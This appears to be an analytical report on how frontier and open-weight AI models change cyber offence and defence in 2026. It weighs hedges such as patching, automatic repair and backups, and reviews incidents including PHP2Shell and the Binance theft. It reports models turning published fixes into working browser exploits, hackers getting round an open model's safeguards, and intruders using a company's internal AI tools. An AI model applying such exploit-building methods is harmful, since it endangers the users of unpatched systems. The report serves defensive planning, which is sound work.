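| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender has missed | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When attackers and defenders put little effort into searching, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives attackers more to use. At high effort, defenders have found nearly everything and attackers find little that is new. Mozilla moved towards the high-effort case when it fixed the Firefox flaws that Mythos found, though nobody knows how many flaws remain.

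The late advantage for defenders depends on several assumptions. An important one is that defenders match the attacker's effort, which trailing-edge organisations don't do. If the defender's effort stays at 1 while the attacker's goes from 1 to 10, the number of usable flaws rises from 0.9 to 9. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it. In practice somebody has to write a fix and users have to install it, so for a hospital *D* should count only the fixes it has installed. Finally, the model assumes that no new flaws appear during the search, but a company that uses AI to write code faster may add flaws as quickly as it removes old ones.

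If attackers and defenders use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws. This overlap departs from the model, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that it favours the defence.

The model has only one attacker, but it is easily extended to many. Suppose the defender has fixed 5 of the 10 flaws, and 20 attackers each find one flaw at random. Each attacker has an even chance of finding a usable flaw, but together they will know, on average, about 4.4 of the 5 that remain. Spreading a capability therefore has much the same effect as increasing it. Fixing all 10 flaws would stop all 20 attackers, which is why thorough repair is worth more after the capability spreads.

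Garfinkel and Dafoe don't expect the pattern in every kind of conflict. A ship can't protect itself completely by firing ever more defensive missiles, partly because they would get in each other's way, so the attacker keeps gaining as both sides add missiles. They left attacks that deceive people, such as phishing emails, for later work. A defender probably can't find and fix every way of fooling an employee. The optimistic end of the table therefore fits a well-funded browser better than a hospital network.

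Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders and 48 claims about its general character, and asked how AI might change each. His conclusion was similarly mixed, with no single answer for the whole domain. According to a summary from CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where he works, defenders could gain more than attackers if AI reliably handled overwhelming defensive work and defenders kept up with the faster discovery of flaws. They could then use their power to slow activity on their own networks, for example by requiring a person to approve a risky action.

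Layers of defence can cope with far more attacks than one might expect, as Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, shows. If each of *n* layers fails with probability *p*, and attackers make *M* independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

*L* = 1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)*ᴹ*

If a defence has ten layers that each fail half the time, a single attack has about a 0.1 per cent chance of success. Over a thousand attacks, the chance that at least one succeeds is 62 per cent. Adding ten more layers brings that back down to 0.1 per cent, so doubling the layers offsets a thousandfold increase in attacks.

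The defender's odds are much worse if attackers learn. An attacker who remembers how to beat each layer needs about 20 failed tries to get through all 20 layers, instead of roughly a million attempts at the whole stack. The defender then depends on noticing the failures. If each failure has a 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm, more than a third of such attackers get through undetected. Harder layers improve the defender's odds a great deal. In Lohn's example, 15 layers each take 20 attempts to break and the defender detects 5 per cent of attempts. Even 100,000 attackers would together have less than a 5 per cent chance of a single success.

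A bank might come close to those figures, but a clinic with one firewall and weak passwords won't. The clinic can't close the gap just by buying 15 products, because products that share code may fail together. It needs defences that someone else builds and runs.

### Installing fixes faster

AI makes the patch gap more dangerous because attackers can turn a published fix into an exploit sooner. Murphy and Stone describe a researcher who asked GPT-4 to study the patches for a flaw in networking software, then used its answer to exploit unpatched systems. They also report that one of them used an older Claude model in a similar way to exploit several serious flaws within hours.

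Suppose an organisation takes 40 days to install fixes. When attackers needed 30 days to write an exploit, the organisation was exposed for 10 days. If attackers need only one day, it is exposed for 39 days. To get back to 10 days of exposure, it must install fixes within 11 days. Even an organisation that catches up with last year's good practice may therefore be worse off than before.

Organisations were already taking longer to install patches before the 2026 models arrived. Verizon's annual study of breaches covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. In that period, software flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time in 19 years, at 31 per cent of cases against 13 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) reports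 that organisations had completely fixed only 26 per cent of critical flaws. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that the average time to patch had grown by almost two weeks, and that Verizon's researchers blamed the backlog more than AI-assisted attacks. Finding more flaws would probably lengthen the backlog.

An organisation can start by measuring how long it takes to install patches and setting a time limit for critical ones. It also needs a complete inventory of its machines, so that none go unpatched because they were forgotten, and one manager with the authority to interrupt other work. Murphy and Stone recommend all of these. Switching on automatic updates for office computers takes days, but testing a fix for a hospital scanner or a factory controller can take months.

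Updating quickly is also risky, because a bad update can stop the machines it was meant to protect. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. A supplier can limit such damage by sending an update to a small share of its customers first, but this leaves the rest exposed a little longer.

Some users can't install a fix because their supplier hasn't passed it on. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, let attackers steal sensitive data from servers. The library's direct users could update quickly. But many firewalls and industrial control systems had a built-in web server that used OpenSSL, and their owners had to wait weeks for each manufacturer to rebuild and test its product. Owners whose manufacturer had gone out of business got no fix.

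### Finding and repairing flaws automatically

The best controlled test of automatic repair is the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. According to the corrected results in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. In the semi-final a year earlier, they had found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent.

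The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11. All 11 flaws were in Java programs, according to CyberScoop. The systems patched none of the six flaws in C, a language in which much basic software is written.

These totals combine the work of seven systems, none of which came close to them alone. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the systems' code and the competition records and found that reliability decided much of the result. The systems that came second and third stopped working partway through. Another lost most of its patching points to a bug in how it submitted patches. A single standard technique could have found about half of the planted flaws, and a system that merely applied such techniques dependably would have finished in the top three. Newer models are much better at finding flaws, but a tool that uses them still has to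 run on large, awkward programs without crashing to protect anyone.

A patch can also pass every automatic test and still be wrong, because it may block only the input used in the test and leave the underlying mistake in place. For this reason, when Zhang and colleagues tried two simpler repair tools on the same 63 flaws, two reviewers checked the results by hand, which took two person-weeks. A maintainer who receives hundreds of machine-written patches has to do the same kind of checking without two reviewers to help.

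Automatic repair helps most where nobody has time to write fixes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, reports that suppliers fixed 96.9 per cent of its findings within its disclosure deadline, so well-staffed suppliers can generally write fixes in time. Volunteer projects have more trouble keeping up, as the backlog from Anthropic's scans showed. Google's free scanning service has led to the same problem. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) acknowledges that finding more flaws gives maintainers more work, and Google is now turning to automated patches.

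The teams published their systems after the contest, but more than half a year later most were still hard for anyone else to run because each depended on the contest's own cloud set-up. OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's open-source security body, now hosts two of the projects and is trying to make them usable. A maintainer who starts today could probably have one of these systems running within weeks or a few months, though users would still have to install the patches.

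The same tools can help attackers. The contest systems had to prove each flaw with an input that triggers it, and such an input is a good start on an exploit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as a general difficulty with defensive AI and considers how to keep the advantage with defenders an open question. Defenders can practically respond to published tools by running them first on the software that most people depend on, since attackers will run them on whatever the maintainers neglect.

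### Rewriting code in memory-safe languages

Memory-safe languages rule out the class of flaws that includes Heartbleed, which let an outsider read memory beyond the data the server should have sent. Many of the flaws that let an attacker run code on a machine remotely belong to the same class. A component rewritten in such a language also requires only one installation by its users.

Rewriting software in a memory-safe language prevents only some flaws. Java is memory-safe, yet in DARPA's contest 23 of the 63 planted flaws and 12 of the 18 real ones were in Java programs. Some of the planted flaws let an attacker trick a program into opening a file outside the folder it was supposed to use, a mistake that no choice of language prevents. A rewrite can also introduce new logic errors, and it may lose old behaviour that nobody documented.

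Rewriting a large product has traditionally taken years, but in 2026 AI cut some very large rewrites to days or months. Testing and deploying the new version can still be slow, especially on equipment that stays in service for decades. Small components that read data from strangers, such as those that open images or handle network connections, are a sensible place to start. Lohn thinks AI is well suited to securing the open-source code of small contributors, because the work is monotonous and involves a lot of code but isn't especially difficult.

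### Secure defaults and liability

A secure default protects customers who never change a setting. The product arrives with automatic updates and two-factor authentication on and remote access off. If 60 per cent of British businesses don't use two-factor authentication, a supplier that turns it on for every customer can achieve more than another awareness campaign.

Such settings make an attack harder but don't rule it out. Kimi K3.1 Pro sometimes took over Doing Life, an AISI test network with similar protections. Customers may also undo the protection when it gets in the way. A supplier can change a default within months in software that updates itself, but devices already in use may keep the old settings until somebody replaces them.

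Suppliers hesitate to use strict settings because these produce complaints and calls for help, while other people bear most of the losses from a breach. Liability is meant to correct this. Murphy and Stone propose letting people sue a company that loses their data in an attack after failing to take reasonable precautions, with a law to set the minimum standard. California already allows some suits of this kind.

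Murphy and Stone's proposal makes the breached organisation pay. Vendor liability would apply the same reasoning to the software's maker. That seems more promising for trailing-edge organisations, because a maker can correct an unsafe product once for all its customers, and small firms, as Murphy and Stone admit, may not know that they could be sued. Volunteers who give code away would need an exemption, or many would stop. A right to sue over lost data also would not cover attacks that only stop a business from working.

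New liability rules usually take years to pass and longer to test in court, but large buyers can act sooner. A health service that refuses to buy equipment without automatic updates gives suppliers a reason to add them for the next tender, and smaller customers who buy the same product also benefit.

### Shared services for small organisations

Murphy and Stone recommend that governments subsidise security audits for small organisations or carry them out themselves. Someone still has to act on the findings. Equifax had an audit and plenty of staff but didn't finish fixing the problems, and a clinic without an IT department is even less likely to. A service that can install updates, watch for intruders and keep backups for hundreds of clients is therefore worth more than an audit.

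Moving to supplier-hosted software has a similar effect. When the supplier fixes a flaw on its own servers, it protects every customer at once. Murphy and Stone note that such products get fixes faster than software that customers run themselves.

The drawback is that a service able to install software on 500 clients' machines gives an intruder the same power, so the provider needs much better security than any client would need alone. It should also be able to cut off one client without affecting the others. Staffing is another limit, and Saxe complains that current security products don't yet let each defender do as much as the models would allow. A government could probably sign up the first clients with an existing provider within months, while a new national service might take a year or two. Either way, the clients still have to agree to hand over control.

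### Tested backups and recovery

Backups let a victim rebuild without paying a ransom, whichever flaw the attacker used. At least one copy must be out of reach of anyone who controls the network, either offline or on a system that blocks changes to stored data for a fixed time. Intruders commonly look for backups before they strike, and an AI agent can do so quickly.

Testing backups means restoring systems from them. An organisation that has only checked that its backup files exist may discover during an attack that the password for them was stored on a machine the attack has encrypted, or that recovery is too slow. If a hospital has 400 machines and its staff can restore 20 a day, recovery takes 20 days, so the hospital should decide in advance which machines to restore first. It should also plan how to keep some services running by hand in the meantime.

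A good backup is not enough in two cases. Restoring the computers does not stop a gang that has copied patient records from threatening to publish them. And if the flaw is still open, the attacker can return as soon as the system is running, possibly through access that the backup preserved. Recovery plans therefore need a clean copy from before the break-in and a way to fix the flaw. A small organisation can make an offline copy within days and should be able to complete a proper test within one to three months.

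### Insurance with a public backstop

Insurance spreads the cost of an attack and can pay for a repair firm that the victim could not otherwise afford. An insurer can also require backups and prompt patching before it sells a policy. But ordinary insurance depends on customers suffering losses at different times.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million to an attack. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If the attacks are independent, more than 25 losses in one year are extremely unlikely, so $25 million is nearly always enough to pay the claims. Now suppose all the clients run the same software, and there is a 1 per cent chance a year that an attack on one flaw costs every client $1 million. The expected loss is still $10 million, but in the year that happens the insurer owes $1 billion and goes bankrupt.

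An insurer that foresees this will raise its prices or exclude mass attacks, which leaves customers without cover when they most need it. Under a public backstop, the government promises to pay losses above a set amount. If that amount were $100 million, the insurer in the example would pay the first $100 million and the government the other $900 million. Several governments already support terrorism insurance in a similar way.

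Insurance money can't restore a cancelled operation, and an unconditional government backstop can make both insurers and clients careless. Policies may also exclude attacks by states. If AI makes attackers harder to identify, victims and insurers will have more disputes over whether that exclusion applies, so a government should settle in advance who decides. A business can buy an ordinary policy in weeks, but a backstop needs legislation and probably takes a year or more.

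### Where to start

The lead times below are rough judgements, and the slowest organisations will exceed them.

| Hedge | Lead time | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Tested backups | 1 to 3 months | The organisation or its service provider |
| Faster installation of fixes | Days for office computers, months for special equipment | The organisation, or only the supplier if it hosts the software |
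| Automatic repair | Weeks to months | Suppliers and maintainers, then users who install the patch |
| Shared services | Months to 2 years | Governments and providers, with the organisation's consent |
| Secure defaults | Months for updatable software, years for old devices | Mainly suppliers |
| Insurance | Weeks for a policy, a year or more for a backstop | The organisation for a policy, governments and insurers for a backstop |
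| Memory-safe code | Months to years | Suppliers, then users who install the new version |
| Vendor liability | Years | Legislatures and courts |

The quickest measures mostly depend on the weakest organisations to carry them out, and the table probably makes these measures look better than they are. Installing the patch that stopped WannaCry was a small job, but many NHS trusts hadn't done it in time. Suppliers' measures take longer to start, but a change to one product can protect thousands of customers who never heard of the problem. When two hedges are expected to give similar protection, a planner should usually prefer the one that requires less work from the clinic.

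Tested backups, faster patching and secure defaults are worth having whether or not the capability spreads. Backups are as useful against a state that wipes data as against a ransomware gang, and software flaws were already the most common way for attackers to get in before the 2026 models appeared. Rewriting code in memory-safe languages is also worthwhile for widely shared code that handles data from untrusted sources, though probably not for every old program. The value of a public backstop depends more on the capability spreading, although a state's worm could also trigger it.

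If open-weight models match GPT-6 Astra by mid-April 2027, as the measured lag suggests, few of these hedges can be ready in time. A small organisation that starts now can still switch on automatic updates, make an offline backup and try restoring from it.

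## What happened when the capability spread in 2026

In April 2026 several people predicted what would happen if criminals got a model like Claude Mythos Preview. Since the end of August anyone has been able to download GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview on some tests. The damage discovered since then is much smaller than the gloomiest warnings suggested, although people who run websites had a frantic October. The reason the damage has been smaller is hard to establish, because defenders had already spent almost five months repairing software by August and some break-ins stay hidden for months.

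### What people predicted

In its April 7 announcement, Anthropic predicted that such capabilities would spread before long, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". The prediction had come true by the end of August. The warning is much harder to check, because a year without severe consequences doesn't refute a claim that they could happen.

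Commentators were less guarded, and Lambert later collected some of their statements. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said on April 10 that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, expected that attackers with the model would have zero-days for practically all software and cause chaos. Both were describing what would happen if the model leaked in April, when software makers had only begun to fix the flaws. In *Claude Mythos #2*, Mowshowitz welcomed the restricted release as a way to give defenders an edge before "a very different era".

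Lambert disagreed at the time in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, but conceded that this case was harder to judge than earlier alarms about open models, which were about more hypothetical dangers such as biological weapons.

In June the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, signed a joint call to act at once. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they warned that frontier models would probably exceed the industry's expectations and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Their advice to company leaders, which they admitted was not new, was to connect fewer systems to the internet, install fixes faster, deal with unsupported equipment, limit who can reach critical systems, and rehearse for a breach.

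Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded that the agencies no longer believed anyone could confine the capability to well-meaning users. Two American agencies signed the statement on June 22, ten days after their government had restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If Uren is right, the statement and the restriction conflict unless the restriction was meant only to delay the spread briefly.

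### An experiment on Firefox and Chrome

The best evidence of what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3 comes from *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, a study by Epoch AI researchers (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). They tested whether the model could exploit the patch gap in Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so a fix is visible in the source code before users receive the version that contains it. The researchers gave the model only the information that was public when each version came out, and up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from a visitor's computer.

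GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. The victim only had to open a web page. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

Preparation cost far more. The whole Firefox project used over $100,000 of computing, including early trials and building a realistic offline test environment, or more than $16,000 for each of the six versions. Ament and colleagues designed the set-up to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but few such hackers have $100,000 for experiments or know how to run them. A well-funded gang, however, could pay that cost once and then attack each new version for about $1,000.

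Firefox now gets an update every week. If the model starts work on the day of a release and takes between 12 hours and two days to build an exploit, the attacker can use it for the remaining five to six and a half days. Even users who install every update on the first day are exposed during that time, because no released version contains the fix yet. Only Mozilla can shorten this part of the patch gap. Ament and colleagues suggest that software makers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and move them from test versions to users sooner.

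Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* describes a similar test from June, in which Mythos Preview started from 18 Firefox fixes and built working exploits for 8 of them. This result is not directly comparable with GLM-5.3's six out of six, because Anthropic counted individual fixes, while Ament and colleagues counted whole releases. An attacker who can choose among several fixes needs only one to work. At a rate of 8 in 18, an attacker with five independent fixes to try would succeed about 95 per cent of the time. Anthropic also set a different goal, running code in the browser.

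Ament and colleagues spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome without success. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because the attacks might have succeeded with better instructions or a stronger open model. Moonshot was about to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the result suggests that a supplier's choices still matter when attackers have a capable model.

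Firefox may be a harder target now too. The attacks on its most recent versions depended on a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it, and Mozilla fixed it on October 27.

The experiment shows that the model is capable enough, but not that criminals are using it this way. An attacker also has to bring victims to the page, as Lambert points out, and avoid detection afterwards. Monitoring by the companies that host GLM-5.3 seems unlikely to hinder the attacker, because the researchers ran the model through several providers, including Z.ai itself, and none refused or blocked the work.

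### The PHP emergency

On October 21 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind some 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that could let an outsider run commands on a web server. The security industry calls the pair PHP2Shell. Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, reports that security teams at Calif, a California firm, and Wiz, a company Google owns, had found both flaws using closed models from OpenAI and Google. If two teams can find the same flaws, attackers with similar models might find them too.

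*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes flaws that were more than a decade old. An audit had found one of them in 2024, but the maintainers left it alone because nobody could see how to exploit it and they had more urgent problems. Many software projects have a list of such theoretical flaws. AI can turn a vague description on that list into a working exploit, so maintainers may have to look again at problems they once had good reason to ignore.

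The maintainers had planned the release for October 22 but moved it up a day after word got out. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, blamed Calif for leaking a video of the exploit at work and the software company Chainguard for publishing fixes six hours early. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to October 17, four days before the release.

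Many owners restricted their services or took them offline. Banks and airlines in Japan did so, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Silcock also names the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, much of the UK government and the BBC's website for its programme *The Traitors*. Defenders therefore caused most of the disruption that the public noticed. Their caution was probably sensible for a bank that didn't know how soon a working exploit would appear, but it also means that a threatened attack can disrupt services even if it fails.

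Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by the next day. Yet officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan told reporters on October 22 that they had not seen one succeed. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, had expected attackers to move much faster.

A few days later, some attempts succeeded against decoy servers that researchers had set up. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes 35 break-ins on decoys that a researcher at the AI company Perplexity had configured to make the attack easy. By October 26, a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts on its own decoys, from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. The security firm Palo Alto Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency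 to PHP2Shell, but withdrew the statement because it could not confirm how the attackers got in.

Skilled defenders were ahead of the attackers. A researcher at the start-up Tolmo said his team built an exploit in less than a day. The head of the security firm Trail of Bits said the firm had an exploit that worked on ordinary servers under normal load. The firm did not release it. The analyst Adrian Sanabria wrote on October 26 that none of the public exploits seemed to work, and that defenders had been lucky "so far".

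At the end of October, Whittaker concluded that the world had largely averted a wave of mass website hacks. On December 3, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. A lack of mass break-ins wouldn't show that it had, because the reaction may have prevented them. Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, describes a worldwide rush to install the fixes, which removed many of the easiest targets within days. Many other servers run old versions of PHP, and the language is also built into routers and storage devices that owners rarely update.

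### GitLab and other October incidents

GitLab, a system programmers use to store and build their code, had several severe flaws within about six weeks. Arghire (2026) reports in *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* that attackers began using one of them a day after its disclosure in September. US government agencies got three days to install a fix, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *CISA warns hackers are exploiting this max severity GitLab flaw*. The attackers' speed is consistent with AI-assisted exploit writing, but skilled people have sometimes been as fast without AI.

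In October GitLab fixed two more flaws with the highest possible severity score. Customers who had installed the October 12 fixes were still exposed to the second flaw (eSecurity Planet, *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update*, 2026). That flaw affected 12 years of releases (The Hacker News, *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE*, 2026).

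Alpine Linux, an operating system that many cloud services use, keeps its code in GitLab and became a target. Arghire (2026), in *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux*, reports that hackers exploited the flaw, whereas The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) describes only an attempt. The project rebuilt the server in any case. Prompt patching evidently does not always protect an organisation. The project found that upgrading GitLab had not removed the danger, because the flaw was in its copy of Ruby, a programming language that GitLab depends on.

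One October case has a clearer link to AI, though the evidence is second-hand. According to Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), a machine-written digest that no person checked before publication, Microsoft blamed a China-aligned group for a break-in at the software company ConnectWise. The group reportedly used a freely available AI security-testing agent against Microsoft 365 accounts at more than 2,250 organisations, and in some cases gained privileged access in under three hours. If the report is right, a state-linked group used a tool that criminals could also download.

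The same digest lists damage with no stated connection to an attacker's AI. For example, the hosting company Zeabur is closing after a breach of 321,810 accounts.

### The part AI played in the Binance theft

The largest known loss of the autumn came on October 29, when thieves took $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. That was more than four times the amount stolen from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025. The FBI blamed both thefts on TraderTraitor, a North Korean state group. North Korea denied any part in the Binance theft.

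AI played two known parts in the Binance heist, according to *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (Markovic, 2026). In June an engineer looking for a popular AI coding tool installed tampered software instead. Binance replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned his role and his colleagues' names. In September they used a fake job interview to get malware onto another employee's machine. In October they used that machine and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' computers.

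The thieves first used AI as bait and later took over the company's own AI tools. In its reported findings, Binance doesn't mention the attackers using a model to find flaws or write the malware. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, notes that the methods resemble those of dozens of North Korean attacks over the past five years. The theft is therefore poor evidence that open-weight models have changed crime, but it does show that a company's own AI tools can help an intruder who is already inside.

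The Binance theft also shows that blocking most attacks offers little protection against a persistent attacker. Binance said it had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026. When one succeeded, the company lost time because it had to work out how to revoke access while the attack was under way. It froze about $2.85 billion with help from other platforms, but the thieves still had roughly $3.5 billion.

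### Strained responders and rising counts

Responding to the October attacks took a lot of skilled labour, even though few of them are known to have worked. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that cyber incident responders were strained, and takes this as a sign that the system was working. But the strain could also mean that responders had hardly any capacity left to handle a week with thousands of successful break-ins.

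Lambert also points to a chart showing an exponential rise in disclosed flaws, but he gives no totals. The main public catalogue gives each flaw a number within its year, and one that Silcock describes in October already had the number 111,943. This gives only a rough idea of the total, because organisations reserve numbers in blocks and leave some unused.

A rise in disclosures mainly shows that people are searching harder for flaws, and those who disclose what they find are mostly defenders. Planners would learn more from the number of flaws that attackers actually use. CISA keeps a list of these, to which it added a GitLab flaw in September, but the list can only include flaws whose use somebody noticed. Its entries also don't show whether the attackers used AI, so even an accurate total for 2026 would not show how many of the flaws were exploited with AI.

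### Would an open Mythos in April have been fine?

By early December the warnings had done unevenly.

| Warning | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: the capability would soon spread | It did, in a little under five months |
| Anthropic: the fallout could be severe | Hurried repairs and service outages, but no publicly known catastrophe from an open model |
| Wiblin: a disaster if criminals had Mythos | No such disaster, though criminals got a comparable model only after months of repairs |
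| Mowshowitz: chaos | A chaotic October for people who run websites and software, much less for everyone else |
| Five Eyes agencies: months, not years | Right about the pace |

In early October, Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made Mythos alarming, yet more than a month after the release of its weights there was little public sign of change. He inferred that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more incidents, but that they would have looked like an acceleration of existing crime. He added that people who warned about open models had in effect made a falsifiable prediction, and that they seemed likely to be wrong.

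He partly revised this on October 30, after the PHP and GitLab disclosures. He still largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it". He now doubted that "fine" was the right word for what was coming, which he described as a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability without predicting collapse. He wrote that the chaos Mowshowitz expected had so far affected only those who run large digital products, but that this could change.

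Lambert is right to ask for predictions that can fail, and the early lack of reported damage is some evidence. WannaCry appeared within a month of the EternalBlue leak, so five or six weeks is long enough for a fast attacker to do great damage. But EternalBlue was a finished exploit, whereas an attacker using a model still has to direct it to find a flaw and build an exploit.

The weakest step in his argument is using the calm after GLM-5.3's release in August to infer what would have happened after a release in April. That calm is little evidence about April, because it may have been due to the defenders' head start. Anthropic's partners had been finding and fixing flaws in their own products since April. A leak on April 7 would have given attackers the same model on the day that most defenders first heard of it.

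The head start can't explain everything. Open-source maintainers were still far behind with repairs in November, and many small organisations install fixes late. PHP and GitLab are among the most widely used programs of their kind, yet both still had critical flaws in October. Attackers could have searched either program with GLM-5.3 from the end of August. If they found the PHP flaws before mid-October, nobody has noticed an attack that used them. This suggests that many attackers were slow to use what they had, and also that defenders had prepared. A leak in April would probably have done more harm than the release in August, mostly through flaws in browsers and operating systems that the partners have since repaired, but nobody can say how much more.

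### Weak attackers, prepared defenders or delayed harm

The small number of known disasters has at least three possible explanations, and a little arithmetic shows why they are hard to tell apart. Suppose attackers launch *N* competent attacks, each succeeds with probability *q*, and a share *r* of the successes has become public by a given date. The expected number of publicly known incidents is

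*I* = *N* × *q* × *r*

A small *I* can come from a low value of any of the three. The figures below are invented.

| Explanation | Competent attacks | Chance of success | Share public so far | Known incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak attackers | 100 | 20% | 50% | 10 |
| Prepared defenders | 1,000 | 2% | 50% | 10 |
| Delayed harm | 1,000 | 20% | 5% | 10 |

The known incidents are the same in each row, but the first two rows each have 20 successful break-ins and the third has 200.

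Some evidence suggests that attackers lacked skill. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round GLM-5.2's safeguards. Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint Security told Axios that many of the AI-written exploits researchers had seen in real use were poor, and that attackers' skill had not caught up with their ambitions. The Firefox experiment fits this view, because GLM-5.3 succeeded only after expensive preparation by skilled people.

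Nobody patches decoy servers, so the success of attacks on them doesn't depend on how well defenders prepared. In the first days after the PHP fixes, decoys received a large number of attempts but few confirmed successes, so attackers' skill was probably the limit in this case. But PHP2Shell was unusually hard to exploit, and attackers might have succeeded more often with an easier flaw.

The argument that defenders were prepared rests on the repairs made since April and the speed of the response in October. Investigators could measure the effect of preparation by comparing organisations that faced the same attacks but patched at different times. If those that patched late suffered far more break-ins, preparation was decisive, but if hardly any organisation suffered one, the attackers were probably weak. This comparison needs reports from victims, many of whom prefer not to publish them.

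Harm may also have happened without anyone noticing. An executive at the security firm Viakoo told SC Media UK that he expected many months of new attacks through the PHP flaws. Spies have reason to stay hidden, and thieves may also need time. The attackers at Binance made their first move in June and took the money on October 29, four to five months later. A gang that began an equally long campaign on August 28, the day the weights of GLM-5.3 became available, would finish between late December 2026 and late January 2027.

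Each explanation calls for a different response from planners. If attackers are weak, planners have some time for slower measures, but only until somebody packages the skill they lack and sells it. If preparation made the difference, cutting its budget because nothing happened would be a serious mistake. If the harm is only delayed, organisations should search their networks for intruders now, especially any server that ran an unpatched version of PHP or GitLab in October.

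## What the hedges cost and who pays

Few of these hedges have a list price. The available figures measure different things, since governments publish budgets, AI companies announce credits for their own products, and contest organisers add up computing bills. Still, they suggest that AI has made it cheap to find flaws and write code, while buildings, installation and careful human review remain expensive.

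### Secure facilities for model weights

The most expensive hedge is SL5, the level of security meant to protect model weights from the most capable states. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published a proposal for full-scale SL5 facilities that would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and build them with industry, after a feasibility study and small prototypes.

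Most of that money would probably buy ordinary computing equipment. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the capital cost of an ordinary one-gigawatt AI data centre at close to $40 billion. Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts for US government customers, some of it for Top Secret work. That is about $38 billion per gigawatt, no more than the ordinary centre. SL5 capacity must cost somewhat more than this suggests, because Amazon's total includes less sensitive facilities and SL5 is stricter than existing rules for classified work. But chips and power apparently cost so much that walls, guards and shielding add little to the total.

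Slower work may be the larger cost. AI Lab Watch, which follows AI companies' safety practices, expects SL5 to be very costly mainly because it would slow development. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* bars outside network connections and doesn't let anyone enter the most sensitive areas alone. It lets so little data leave the protected zone that training one model across several sites may be impossible. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the standard, said in *Security* that dividing up information as US intelligence programmes do would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". Epoch AI estimates that owning and running an ordinary one-gigawatt data centre costs $8.5 billion a year. Losing a tenth of its capacity to security rules would cost $850 million a year, not counting delayed products.

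A facility that only runs finished models is simpler. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that proven technology is good enough to build one now, though the facility's fixed software and limited connections would rule out most commercial uses.

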